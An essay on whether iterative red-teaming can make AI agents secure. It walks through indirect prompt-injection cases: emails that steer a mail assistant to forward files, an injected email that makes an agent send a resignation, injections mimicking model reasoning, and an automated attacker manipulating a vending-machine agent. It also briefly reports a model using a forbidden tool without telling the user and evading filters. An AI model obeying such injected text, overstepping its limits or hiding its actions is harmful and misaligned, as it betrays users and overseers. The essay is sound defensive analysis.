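# Whether iterative red-teaming can establish security for agentic AI systems

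## Agents, attacks and what it means to establish security

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read mail, browse the web, run code or send messages, while a chatbot only writes replies. In red-teaming, people or programs working for a system's defenders deliberately attack it to find weaknesses before somebody else does. Companies that build agents attack a version, repair what broke, and then attack the repaired version. Microsoft calls these rounds "break-fix" cycles in a list of lessons from its own red-teaming. Researchers and developers disagree about what the repetition can prove, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because people use the word "secure" for at least four different things.

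### How an agent works, and how a stranger can steer it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US standards agency NIST, gives a working definition of an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Such a system has at least one generative model, plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and lets it choose among actions. The system runs in a loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides this loop into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

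An office employee's AI assistant might have three tools, for reading her mail, searching her files and sending messages in her name. If she asks it which unread emails are urgent, the model calls the mail tool, and the scaffolding pastes the text of the emails into the model's input. That input now contains the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and whatever strangers have written to her. The model uses all of this text to produce the next step, which may be another tool call or the finished summary.

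CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data into one input, and that the lack of a clear separation between the two is a very old problem in computer security. An attacker can exploit this by sending an employee an ordinary-looking business email that includes a request for her AI assistant to find the tax documents and forward them to a given address. If the model treats the request as part of its job, it already has the tools to find and send the documents.

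OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives almost the same example for the company's browser agent, and adds one that OpenAI's automated attacker found in testing. The attacker put a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

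Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content the agent reads, to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. CAISI's "agent hijacking" is a form of it. Greshake and colleagues described the technique in 2023. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the attacker needs no access to the channel between user and agent, only the ability to place content where the agent will find it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that a substantial fraction of attacks still worked, that greater capability alone did not make models more resistant, and that agents rarely refused an injected instruction outright.

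### One round on the mail assistant

A round of red-teaming begins with a fixed version of the system, with one model and one set of standing instructions, filters and tools. If the developer changes any of these during the round, the combined results won't describe any single version.

Next the testers write a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and what they want. Dehghantanha distinguishes five classes of adversary: outsiders who deal with the agent directly, people who control content it will read, suppliers who tamper with its components, insiders, and anyone who has taken over a service it relies on. For the mail assistant, the testers might choose an attacker who controls content. This attacker can send the employee mail, cannot see the rest of the assistant's input, and wants one of her files. The testers also set an attacker budget, meaning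 the attempts, time, money or computation they assume the attacker will use. Here it might be 200 emails.

Choices like these change the results considerably. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each entrant controlled part of one outside source, much as the sender of an email does, but could also read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That seems right for access. It is less clear for skill, since a later attacker may be better than the entrants.

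Human attackers are slow and expensive, but they are often still the most effective. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a competition with over 500 participants alongside their automated methods, and the human entrants broke every scenario in the comparison. Automated attackers are programs, usually language models, that propose an attack, observe the result and try again. They can make far more attempts than humans can, and OpenAI says its automated attacker found strategies that its human red-teaming campaign had not.

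Whether attackers may change their attack matters more than who they are. A static test set is a fixed list of known attacks, which takes little effort to replay. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence. CAISI, working with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, measured the difference on agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the public test suite AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest attack the team developed against this model succeeded 81% of the time, on user tasks the team had not used during development. Nasr and colleagues found a wider gap when they tested two published defences that work by changing the prompt. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

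Evaluations differ in what they count as a successful attack. In one scenario of the competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker uses a fake marketing message to try to get it to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge graded whether the visible reply concealed it. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if both happened. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) distinguishes covert successes, in which the agent carries out the injected instruction and still returns a normal-looking answer, from overt ones, in which it mentions the injected action and so gives the user a chance to notice. The usual measure counts both as successes. In the competition, where concealment was required, an attack that got the assistant to send off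 the tax documents would have counted as a failure if the assistant then admitted it, even though the documents had already been sent.

The developer now hardens the system by retraining the model, adding filters or restricting tools, and the testers attack again. If they replay only the attacks that the developer has just defended against, they learn little beyond whether those defences work. A careful retest therefore adds held-out attacks, which the testers kept out of the hardening work, and checks that the assistant can still do its job. *INFUSE* found that strengthened instructions were the most effective single defence it evaluated, and that their effect on ordinary usefulness varied by model. The hardened assistant's level of security then becomes the baseline for the next round.

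### Counting the successes

Each round produces an attack success rate, which has two common forms. The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The rate per task is the number of tasks (many papers call them "scenarios") in which at least one attempt succeeded, divided by the total number of tasks attacked. The two rates can differ greatly, as results for two models developed by Anthropic show. The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from its system card, the document of test results that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, and apply to the model with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

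| Test | Attempts | Successful attempts | Tasks broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, public competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | about 12,000 in all | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding (Anthropic) | 200 per task | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer screen (Anthropic) | 200 per task | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

The coding and computer-use agents differ in how widely attacks succeeded across tasks, although the third column alone makes all three agents look equally secure. In the coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, spread over a third of the tasks. In the computer-use test, all of the about 15 successes were on a single task, where about one in 13 attempts succeeded, and no attempt succeeded on the other 13 tasks.

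If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, an attacker with *k* attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.56% and *k* = 200, that is about 67%, or about 27 of the 40 coding tasks. Anthropic counted 13. The chance of success evidently varies between tasks, and some may be impossible to break. CAISI found the same unevenness at much higher success rates. Across five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful script or emailing out a user's files, single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. If all five tasks had been equally vulnerable, it would have risen to practically 100%.

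The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on an extra filter for another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, the coding attacker's success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken tasks rose from 8 to 11. This may well be due to chance, but a developer who reported only one of these figures could claim either an improvement or a setback.

An attack success rate also depends on its denominator. In the competition, entrants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report the lower figure and define it clearly. In a post about its browser agent, Anthropic divides by only the attacks that the model encountered. None of these choices is wrong, but if one source reports 1% and another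 2%, the first rate could be the higher of the two when both are calculated with the same denominator.

Which attack success rate matters depends on who is assessing the risk. The employee with the mail assistant needs the rate per task at a realistic number of attempts, because she wants to know whether a persistent attacker will get her files at least once. The company that sells the assistant to 100,000 people must also consider an attacker who sends each of them a single email. If the 0.5% rate per attempt carried over, that attacker would succeed 500 times.

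### Four things "secure" can mean

Suppose the mail assistant has been through several rounds and the developer announces that it is secure. The developer might be making any of these claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. No known attack works.
2. A stated attacker succeeds less often than a stated rate.
3. An attack costs more than it yields.
4. No attack of a stated class exists.

The known-attack claim is the easiest to check, because the developer only has to replay every attack on file and confirm that the assistant resists them all. Nasr and colleagues tested two prompt-based defences that came close to meeting this standard, but an attacker who was free to adapt defeated both.

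The rate claim covers attacks that nobody has written down yet, provided they come from the kind of attacker the testers described. For the mail assistant, the claim might be that an outsider who can send 200 emails but cannot see the assistant's other input obtains a file in fewer than one task in a hundred. The claim has no definite meaning unless it specifies the attacker, the budget and the denominator. It also needs enough tests to support the stated rate.

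The cost claim depends on the attacker's motives. It can be true even if attacks exist and are well known, as long as nobody gains by using them. OpenAI has something like this in mind when it describes its cycle of finding and fixing attacks as a way to keep raising the cost of exploitation, and it says in the same post that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Emails cost almost nothing to send, so someone attacking the mail assistant would have to be deterred by the work of finding an attack that succeeds, or by the risk that somebody notices the attempts and blocks the sender. The developer would also need some idea of what the employee's files are worth to a thief.

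Cryptographers are used to the no-attack claim. Nasr and colleagues note that formal security properties usually cover all possible attackers within some limit on computing power, including attackers nobody has thought of. For the mail assistant, such a claim could be that no text in an incoming email can make it send a file to an address outside the company. Testers could refute this with one counterexample, but establishing it would require showing how the system prevents it, for instance that the sending tool rejects outside addresses whatever the model outputs.

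The order reflects how much each claim covers, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. An assistant could satisfy the cost claim and still fail the known-attack claim if a known attack works on it but gains the attacker nothing of value.

Much of the argument over repeated red-teaming arises because people are defending different claims on this list. Those who think that enough rounds will make attacks too expensive are defending the cost claim. Those who say that testing can never show a system to be secure generally mean the no-attack claim, and on that reading they have a strong case. A third group would restrict what the agent can do, so that the no-attack claim holds by design for a few dangerous actions. A fourth would settle for the rate claim, certified for one version and for a limited time. These groups also disagree about facts, especially about whether fixing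 known attacks stops new ones.

All four claims are about attacks by outsiders. An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. The mail assistant, for example, might delete a folder of messages because it judged them to be clutter. CAISI lists such behaviour by "uncompromised models" as a security risk of agents, separate from hostile data and backdoors planted in a model. Developers can test for it too, but with a different method: they give the agent ordinary work with clear restrictions and no hostile input, and count how often it oversteps. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 covers prompt injection in one chapter and the model's own conduct in another. The conduct chapter includes a case from internal use in which a near-final version of the model fetched a web page with a command-line tool that its instructions had ruled out for that purpose, and did not tell the user.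 Anthropic saw attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

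## The case that repeated rounds make attacks too expensive

Most security measures make an attack cost more than it is worth rather than make it impossible, and people have generally accepted that as security. Anyone could in principle break a modern cipher by trying every key, so cryptographers choose keys long enough that nobody can afford the search. Ordinary software also gets some protection of this kind. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, says that zero-days, flaws known only to the attacker, have been so hard to find and exploit that using them often took the resources of a state.

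Vassilev thinks developers should aim for the same position with AI. In NIST's announcement of June 2026, he recommends that red teams constantly search for new attacks, that developers keep updating their guardrails against what the red teams find, and that organisations plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack gets through. His goal is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". The announcement accompanied his proof that no finite set of guardrails stops every hostile prompt, so he doesn't expect repeated rounds to remove every attack. The goal is compatible with the proof because an attacker can know that a successful prompt exists without knowing what it is or how much it will cost to find.

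If each attempt costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, one success costs *c*/*p* on average. An attack on something worth *V* loses money when *c*/*p* is greater than *V*. Suppose the employee with the mail assistant has a file worth $1,000 to a thief, and one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. The thief loses money only if an attempt costs more than 50 cents, counting preparation and the risk of getting caught. Developers can use red-teaming to estimate *p* and, through hardening, reduce it. They learn much less from it about *c* and *V*, which they have to estimate some other way.

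### OpenAI's loop

OpenAI described its own version of the cycle in its December 2025 post on the Atlas browser agent, which can view pages, click and type much as the user would.

The loop starts with an attacker, which is a language model. OpenAI trains it to write injections that get the browser agent to carry out a harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer. The training method is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that the model becomes more likely to make similar ones. The harmful tasks can take tens or hundreds of steps, and the reward may come only at the end. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle rare and delayed rewards.

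Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond to the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. If the agent detected the trick, the attacker can see where and what gave it away. It then revises the draft and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary. A stranger who sends the mail assistant a malicious email learns far less, often only whether the file arrived.

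OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to the attacks that the agent currently fails to resist. Successful attacks also often expose gaps outside the model, such as in the monitoring or in the safety instructions that OpenAI places in the model's input, and staff can repair those separately. OpenAI followed this process for the update it announced in December 2025. After the automated attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI retrained the model, strengthened the safeguards, and released the new model to all Atlas users. The attacker can then start on the new version. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a technique in real attacks, it can add that to the loop too.

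OpenAI claims three advantages over outside attackers: inside access to its models and knowledge of its own defences, large amounts of computing power, and the ability to find and fix weaknesses before anyone else exploits them. The inside access looks like the most durable advantage, because OpenAI's attacker model has access to reasoning that outsiders are not shown. The advantage in computing power is real against a lone criminal but less certain against a government or all the agent's potential attackers combined. The value of speed depends on how long an attack stays secret and how much harm an attacker can do before OpenAI notices.

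OpenAI does not claim that the loop will end. It concedes that prompt injection, which it compares to online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and says the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task allows and to give it narrow instructions, which suggests that OpenAI does not consider the remaining risk negligible.

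Some security researchers doubt that repeated red-teaming addresses the main problem. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who accepts that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but says such methods "don't change the underlying dynamic". He wants much clearer boundaries on what these systems may do and whose instructions they follow. Someone who holds the cost view can agree with him about the dynamic and still argue that making attacks more expensive helps, as locks help against burglary. Eriksen also asks whether the remaining risk is worth it for everyday users, which is harder to answer because it depends on how much the cost of attacks has risen.

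### What OpenAI has reported since

In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu focus more on what happens after an attack succeeds. They say the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble scams aimed at employees. In 2025, for example, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that used a plausible email about a company restructuring. It worked 50% of the time when tested with one specific user request. Filters that try to separate malicious text from ordinary text usually miss such attacks, because catching them requires recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

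Shadwell and Spânu compare the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes fool the worker, so its software caps the refunds. ChatGPT has a comparable check, called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The check then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. Measures like these reduce *V*, the attacker's gain, which is also the purpose of Vassilev's advice to limit the damage. Retraining reduces *p* instead, but both approaches fit the cost view equally well.

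In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger version of its automated attacker in *GPT‑Red* (2026). The new model, GPT-Red, learned to attack through self-play, in which it trained at the same time as a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and still completing their original task, so they could not do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI gave this training about as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after its initial training on text. It then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

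OpenAI had used weaker forerunners of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3, so the post covers several rounds. One forerunner found a class of attack in which the injected text imitates the model's own private reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for what it calls direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol fails a sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. GPT-Red's own direct injections succeed 0.05% of the time. OpenAI says the model's ordinary capabilities did not suffer.

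If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need on average about one attempt at a 95% success rate, ten at 10%, and 2,000 at 0.05%. A sixfold drop in failures over four months would then raise the attacker's cost sixfold, provided the price of an attempt stayed the same. All the figures are OpenAI's own, and the lowest one describes attacks by GPT-Red on a model that trained against GPT-Red, so it doesn't show how well that training protects against a different attacker. Direct evidence about cost would require measuring attackers' time and effort, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it found a rise in attack effort.

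One result in the same post seems to count against the cost view. After training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, including production models up to GPT-5.5, even though earlier rounds had already hardened some of those models. A defender of the cost view would answer that building this attacker took an enormous amount of computation, far more than most criminals can pay for. That answer is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that so much computation was necessary. Human attackers also had some success against GPT-5.1. In a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, they broke 13% of the scenarios, while GPT-Red broke 84%.

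OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy whose tool calls it could observe. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Rehearsal like this weakens detection as a deterrent, because an attacker with a good enough copy can make nearly all the attempts in private and risk being noticed only once or twice. The copy need not come from the developer, since anyone who can subscribe to the mail assistant can practise by sending malicious email to their own account.

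### If every weakness is equally hard to find

A simple model shows why repeated rounds might work very well. Suppose an agent has 1,000 weaknesses, and each attempt by a tester or an attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding any given one. In each round, testers make 50,000 attempts, and the developer then repairs every weakness they found.

A given weakness remains undiscovered after the first round with probability (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000, or about 0.607, so about 607 weaknesses remain. An attacker who then makes 1,000 attempts has roughly a 1% chance of finding any particular one of them and can expect about 6 successes, compared with 10 before the round. The employee with the mail assistant would therefore notice very little benefit, since the attacker is still almost certain to get in.

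With ten rounds, about 0.7% of the weaknesses (0.607¹⁰) escape every round, which leaves about 7. The attacker now expects 0.07 successes, and only about one such attacker in 15 gets in at all.

Each round takes the developer 50,000 attempts and multiplies the number an attacker needs per success by about 1.65. An attacker needs about 165 attempts per success after one round, 14,800 after ten and 2.2 million after twenty. During the nineteenth round, the number needed for a single success passes the total the developer has made since the beginning. If real agents behaved like this, a developer who kept running rounds would eventually make attacks too expensive.

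The result depends heavily on how rare the individual weaknesses are. Suppose instead that the agent has a million weaknesses, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of turning up on an attempt. Before any testing, an attacker with 1,000 attempts again expects 10 successes, so the initial success rate doesn't distinguish the two agents. But ten rounds, totaling half a million attempts, now find only about 0.5% of the weaknesses and reduce the attacker's expected successes from 10 to 9.95.

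Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, gave a similar example for ordinary software in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). He imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours on average. An attacker would find one of them in about 1,000 hours of testing. A defender who tested for a million hours would have only about a 0.1% chance of having found that particular bug.

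A developer can partly tell which situation applies by comparing rounds. The success rate of fresh attacks falls noticeably from round to round if there are a thousand fairly common weaknesses, but hardly changes if there are a million rare ones. Vassilev thinks there are effectively limitless ways to hide harmful intent in human language, which suggests the second case. But a million malicious emails might all exploit one underlying mistake, and a single round of retraining might remove it. The drop OpenAI reports for attacks that imitate the model's reasoning suggests that something like this can happen within a class of attack.

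### If some weaknesses are much harder to find than others

Real weaknesses presumably differ a lot in difficulty. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) studied the reliability of evolving software in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, and Anderson's 2002 paper applies their mathematics to security. The result is less encouraging than the simple model's result after ten rounds. After a long period of testing and repair, the chance that the next test finds a failure is about *K*/*t*, where *t* is the total amount of testing so far and *K* is a constant that depends on how good the software was to begin with. Ten times as much testing therefore makes that chance about ten times smaller.

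If each test has a probability *ε* of finding a particular bug, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* tests is about e^(−*εt*). The bug therefore adds *ε* × e^(−*εt*) to the chance that the next test finds a bug. This amount is tiny for easy bugs, because testers have almost certainly found them already, and for extremely hard bugs, because hardly any test will find them. It is largest when *ε* equals 1/*t*, so after a million tests most of that chance comes from bugs that about one test in a million would find. If the software started with about the same number of bugs in every tenfold range of *ε*, the contributions add up to *K*/*t*.

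Anderson's full derivation, in an appendix, borrows temperature and entropy from physics. It includes an upper limit on the failure rate. If developers remove bugs as fast as testers find them and nobody adds new ones, the expected failure rate can only fall. The present rate therefore cannot be higher than the average rate so far, which is the number of bugs found divided by the number of tests. Anderson then argues that over a wide range of testing times the real rate stays close to a curve of the form *K*/*t*.

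The two models give very different forecasts even when their first-round results are the same. In this table, an attacker in either model needs 165 attempts per success after one round of 50,000 attempts.

| Rounds completed | Developer's total attempts | Attacker's attempts per success, equal difficulty | Attacker's attempts per success, varied difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 165 | 165 |
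| 5 | 250,000 | 1,220 | 825 |
| 10 | 500,000 | 14,800 | 1,650 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 2.2 million | 3,300 |

After ten rounds, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts can expect 0.6 successes in the varied model, compared with 0.07 in the simple one. The developer would need about 90 rounds to reduce the varied model's figure to 0.07. Each round also adds less protection than the one before. The second round doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs per success, but the eleventh increases it by only 10%.

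In the varied model, the developer's total attempts are always about 300 times the number an attacker needs for one success. More rounds raise both numbers in proportion, so the developer never catches up as it would in the simple model. The cost argument could still hold, because the developer's work protects every user against every attacker, and a developer with plenty of computing power may pay much less per attempt than an attacker does. Inside access might also make each of the developer's attempts more productive. But these advantages have to make up a factor of 300 before the developer can protect the agent for less than it costs to break it once. The figure of 300 comes from the invented numbers, and it might be much larger or smaller for a real agent.

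The attacker can spread costs as well. Vassilev warns that once somebody finds a flaw in one company's system, an attacker usually soon exploits it in another system that shares it. If 100,000 people use the same mail assistant, a thief who finds one working email after 1,650 attempts can then send it to all of them. The thief has to recover the cost from the group as a whole rather than from each victim, so *V* should include everything the thief can steal before the developer notices and repairs the flaw.

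### What happened in ordinary software

Software engineers have found and fixed flaws for decades, and most of their experience fits the slower model. Anderson reports a rule, familiar to people who build safety-critical systems, that a large program needs at least 100,000 hours of testing if it should run for 100,000 hours between failures. The rule goes back to a study of IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s.

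Security flaws might behave differently from ordinary bugs, because attackers look for them on purpose. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla used a public database to test whether finding and fixing flaws was depleting the supply. He looked closely at Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If the supply were running low, people should have found fewer flaws as each product aged, but he found no clear decline in any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a product, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the data in a way he knew exaggerated depletion, half of the flaws disappeared in about two and a half years. He could not rule out that there was no depletion.

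Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), reached a more hopeful result with better data on one system. They studied seven and a half years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. Their most useful measure counts reports of the 87 flaws that were already in the code when the study began, so flaws in new code could not obscure any progress. These reports fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A fitted model estimated that the expected rate fell from 0.051 reports a day at the start to 0.024 at the end, and that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by then. Progress was still slow, as half of the reported old flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years.

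Ozment and Schechter also tried fitting seven mathematical models to the data, which gives a rough test of the two forecasts in the table. Under the equal-difficulty model, the discovery rate falls exponentially, by the same proportion in each period. Exponential models did not fit the data. Only Musa's logarithmic model fit acceptably, and in that model the rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, as *K*/*t* does. The result favours the slower forecast, though it comes from only 87 flaws in one system, OpenBSD.

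The two studies' results may differ partly because of how long the studies ran. In OpenBSD, the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Two of Rescorla's four products had been on the market for little more than three years when he collected his data, so he might have missed a decline of the same size. A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, supports this explanation. They followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and concluded that both became more secure with time. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones.

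None of this measures the attacker's cost directly. Ozment and Schechter point out that the number of vulnerability reports depends on how many people are looking, how long they look and how skilled they are, none of which the reports record. A decline in reports could mean that flaws had become harder to find or that people had lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes, an example of effort and results moving together. A company that runs its own automated attacker does know how many attempts it made in each round, so it could publish attacks found per thousand attempts.

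Agents also change faster than OpenBSD did, which affects the forecast. At least 61% of OpenBSD's code stayed the same throughout the seven and a half years, so repairs had time to accumulate. OpenAI released several new production models between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.6 in well under a year. Each new model, and each new tool that a developer connects to it, may bring weaknesses that earlier rounds never tested. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* describes the same problem in ordinary software. If developers add new code in each cycle, its flaws can offset all the gains from fixing old ones, so the software never becomes more dependable. For an agent, each release would then move the *t* in *K*/*t* partly back towards zero, by an amount that depends on how much of the earlier training carries over to the new model.

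Agents are also better off than the software of 2004 in how fixes reach users, which was the source of much of Rescorla's pessimism. Attackers could learn about a flaw from the vendor's patch, and many machines stayed unpatched for months, so finding a flaw could cause more break-ins than it prevented. Rescorla noted that the balance might change if vendors could fix flaws without disclosing them. OpenAI can do roughly this with a model that runs on its own servers, because it can replace the model for everyone without publishing the attacks that led to the change. This supports OpenAI's claim to an advantage in speed, but developers who let others download and run their models do not have this advantage.

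The choice of testers also matters, because both models assume that testers and attackers tend to find the same weaknesses. Anderson mentions that one person can test software until it seems very reliable, and a second tester can then quickly find several bugs. His later paper adds that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. A single automated attacker, however strong, could miss the same weaknesses in round ten as in round one. OpenAI trains GPT-Red against varied defenders and plans to continue with human and outside red-teamers, which should help, but the number of attempts alone would still overstate how much testing the agent has had.

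Anderson also describes a technology that seemed hard to attack mostly because few people had tried. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry took an interest in them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. The weaknesses were related, so finding the first made the others much easier to find. Defenders can also benefit when weaknesses are related, as software developers did when they learned to prevent whole families of memory errors. But a developer who sees few successful attacks on an agent should ask how many people have seriously tried to attack it.

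### If AI makes attacks cheaper as well

One objection is that attackers can use AI too. Even if repeated rounds increase the number of attempts needed for a success, automation may cut the cost of each attempt by more. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a test by the security firm Dreadnode, in which a single operator gave an AI agent its goals in plain language. The agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's language model Llama Scout in about three hours, with an attack success rate of 85%. The target was a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the rate is weak evidence about current leading models. The reduced labour is more relevant to the objection, because work that used to require scripting skills now takes much less expertise.

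Anderson's 2002 paper contains the basis of a good reply, although it is about publishing source code. He argued that when flaws become easier for everyone to find, both attackers and testers find them faster, and under the assumptions behind *K*/*t* the two effects cancel exactly.

In the varied model, the attacker needs 1,650 attempts per success after ten rounds. If a new tool makes every attempt ten times cheaper, those 1,650 attempts cost as much as 165 did before, which erases the developer's gains from every round after the first. If the developer then buys the same tool and spends as much as the first ten rounds cost, it can make 5 million more attempts, for 5.5 million in all. An attacker then needs about 18,000 attempts per success. At the new price, these cost about as much as 1,800 did before, slightly more than the original 1,650.

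But the developer had to pay for the testing again to regain roughly the security it had before. Until it finished, attackers had the new tool and the agent had only the old protection. The reply is therefore a much stronger argument for continuous testing than for any particular number of rounds. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the people behind the Dreadnode test, similarly says in the Help Net Security article that the attack techniques are already public, and that it matters more whether defenders can probe their systems continuously before real attackers do.

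Some differences favour the developer. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so that attackers cannot use the skills GPT-Red has learned. Many leading models also refuse to help with attacks in sensitive categories, which makes attacks harder for outsiders. These refusals are a weak barrier, though, and they also hinder honest testers. Dheekonda's team ran into them, and for the Llama Scout test it used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the attacker.

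Anderson compares attackers to bandits in the Wild West, who can concentrate on any one bank while the sheriff's men have to defend them all. An attacker with a cheap automated tool can try it on many companies' agents and then focus on the weakest. OpenAI can respond with one of its largest training runs. A small company that builds a mail assistant on OpenAI's model benefits from that training at no extra cost, but it has to test its own tools, filters and instructions itself, on a much smaller budget.

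## The case that testing can never show a system to be secure

Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming because he thinks nobody can make an AI system completely secure against hostile prompts. Many security researchers would agree, for various reasons. Some argue that a failed attack shows little about whether a system is secure, some that there are too many possible inputs to test, and some, like Vassilev, argue from mathematical logic. People often treat these arguments as one, although some are much stronger than others.

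### A failed attack shows only that this attack failed

Suppose testers send the mail assistant 10,000 malicious emails and none of them works. These results would not rule out that the next one will work. A single success, however, would show that the assistant has a weakness.

The best-known statement of this asymmetry comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Structured programming* (1969) that tests can reveal bugs in a program but can never establish that it has none. People usually quote the sentence without his reason, which was that programs have far too many possible inputs for a sample to demonstrate correctness. He concluded that a proof should depend only on the text of the program. The sentence is false for a program with few inputs. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that trying every input proves such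 a program correct, and that tests at least show whether a program works on the inputs tested. One of his examples is a function claimed to work for any date within 10,000 years of today. That covers only about 7.3 million dates, which a computer could easily check.

Testing provides weaker evidence of security for an agent than for conventional software. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a malicious email that failed once may work when the attacker sends it again. The outcome also depends on the rest of the input, so the same email might fail when an employee asks the assistant for a summary and succeed when she asks it to clear her inbox.

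Experience also led security analysts to distrust testing. In the early years of the field, they searched systems for flaws and tried to remove them, a method known as "penetrate and patch". *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull et al., 1994) reports that in most cases the work never ended, because more flaws always seemed to appear. Some repairs introduced new flaws, and some flaws could not be repaired because the system depended on them to operate. The mail assistant has this last kind of weakness, since it can't do its job without reading what strangers write.

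From March 1972 to June 1973, two US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, studied Multics, an operating system whose designers had made security a priority. They reported its vulnerabilities in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they wrote that these vulnerabilities were significant even though Multics was more secure than other systems of its time, and than those of 2002. They thought the individual flaws mattered much less than their demonstration that malicious software, such as a trap door, could subvert the system's protection. A trap door is a hidden entrance that opens only for someone who knows how to trigger it, so testers who don't know the trigger can work for years and see nothing unusual.

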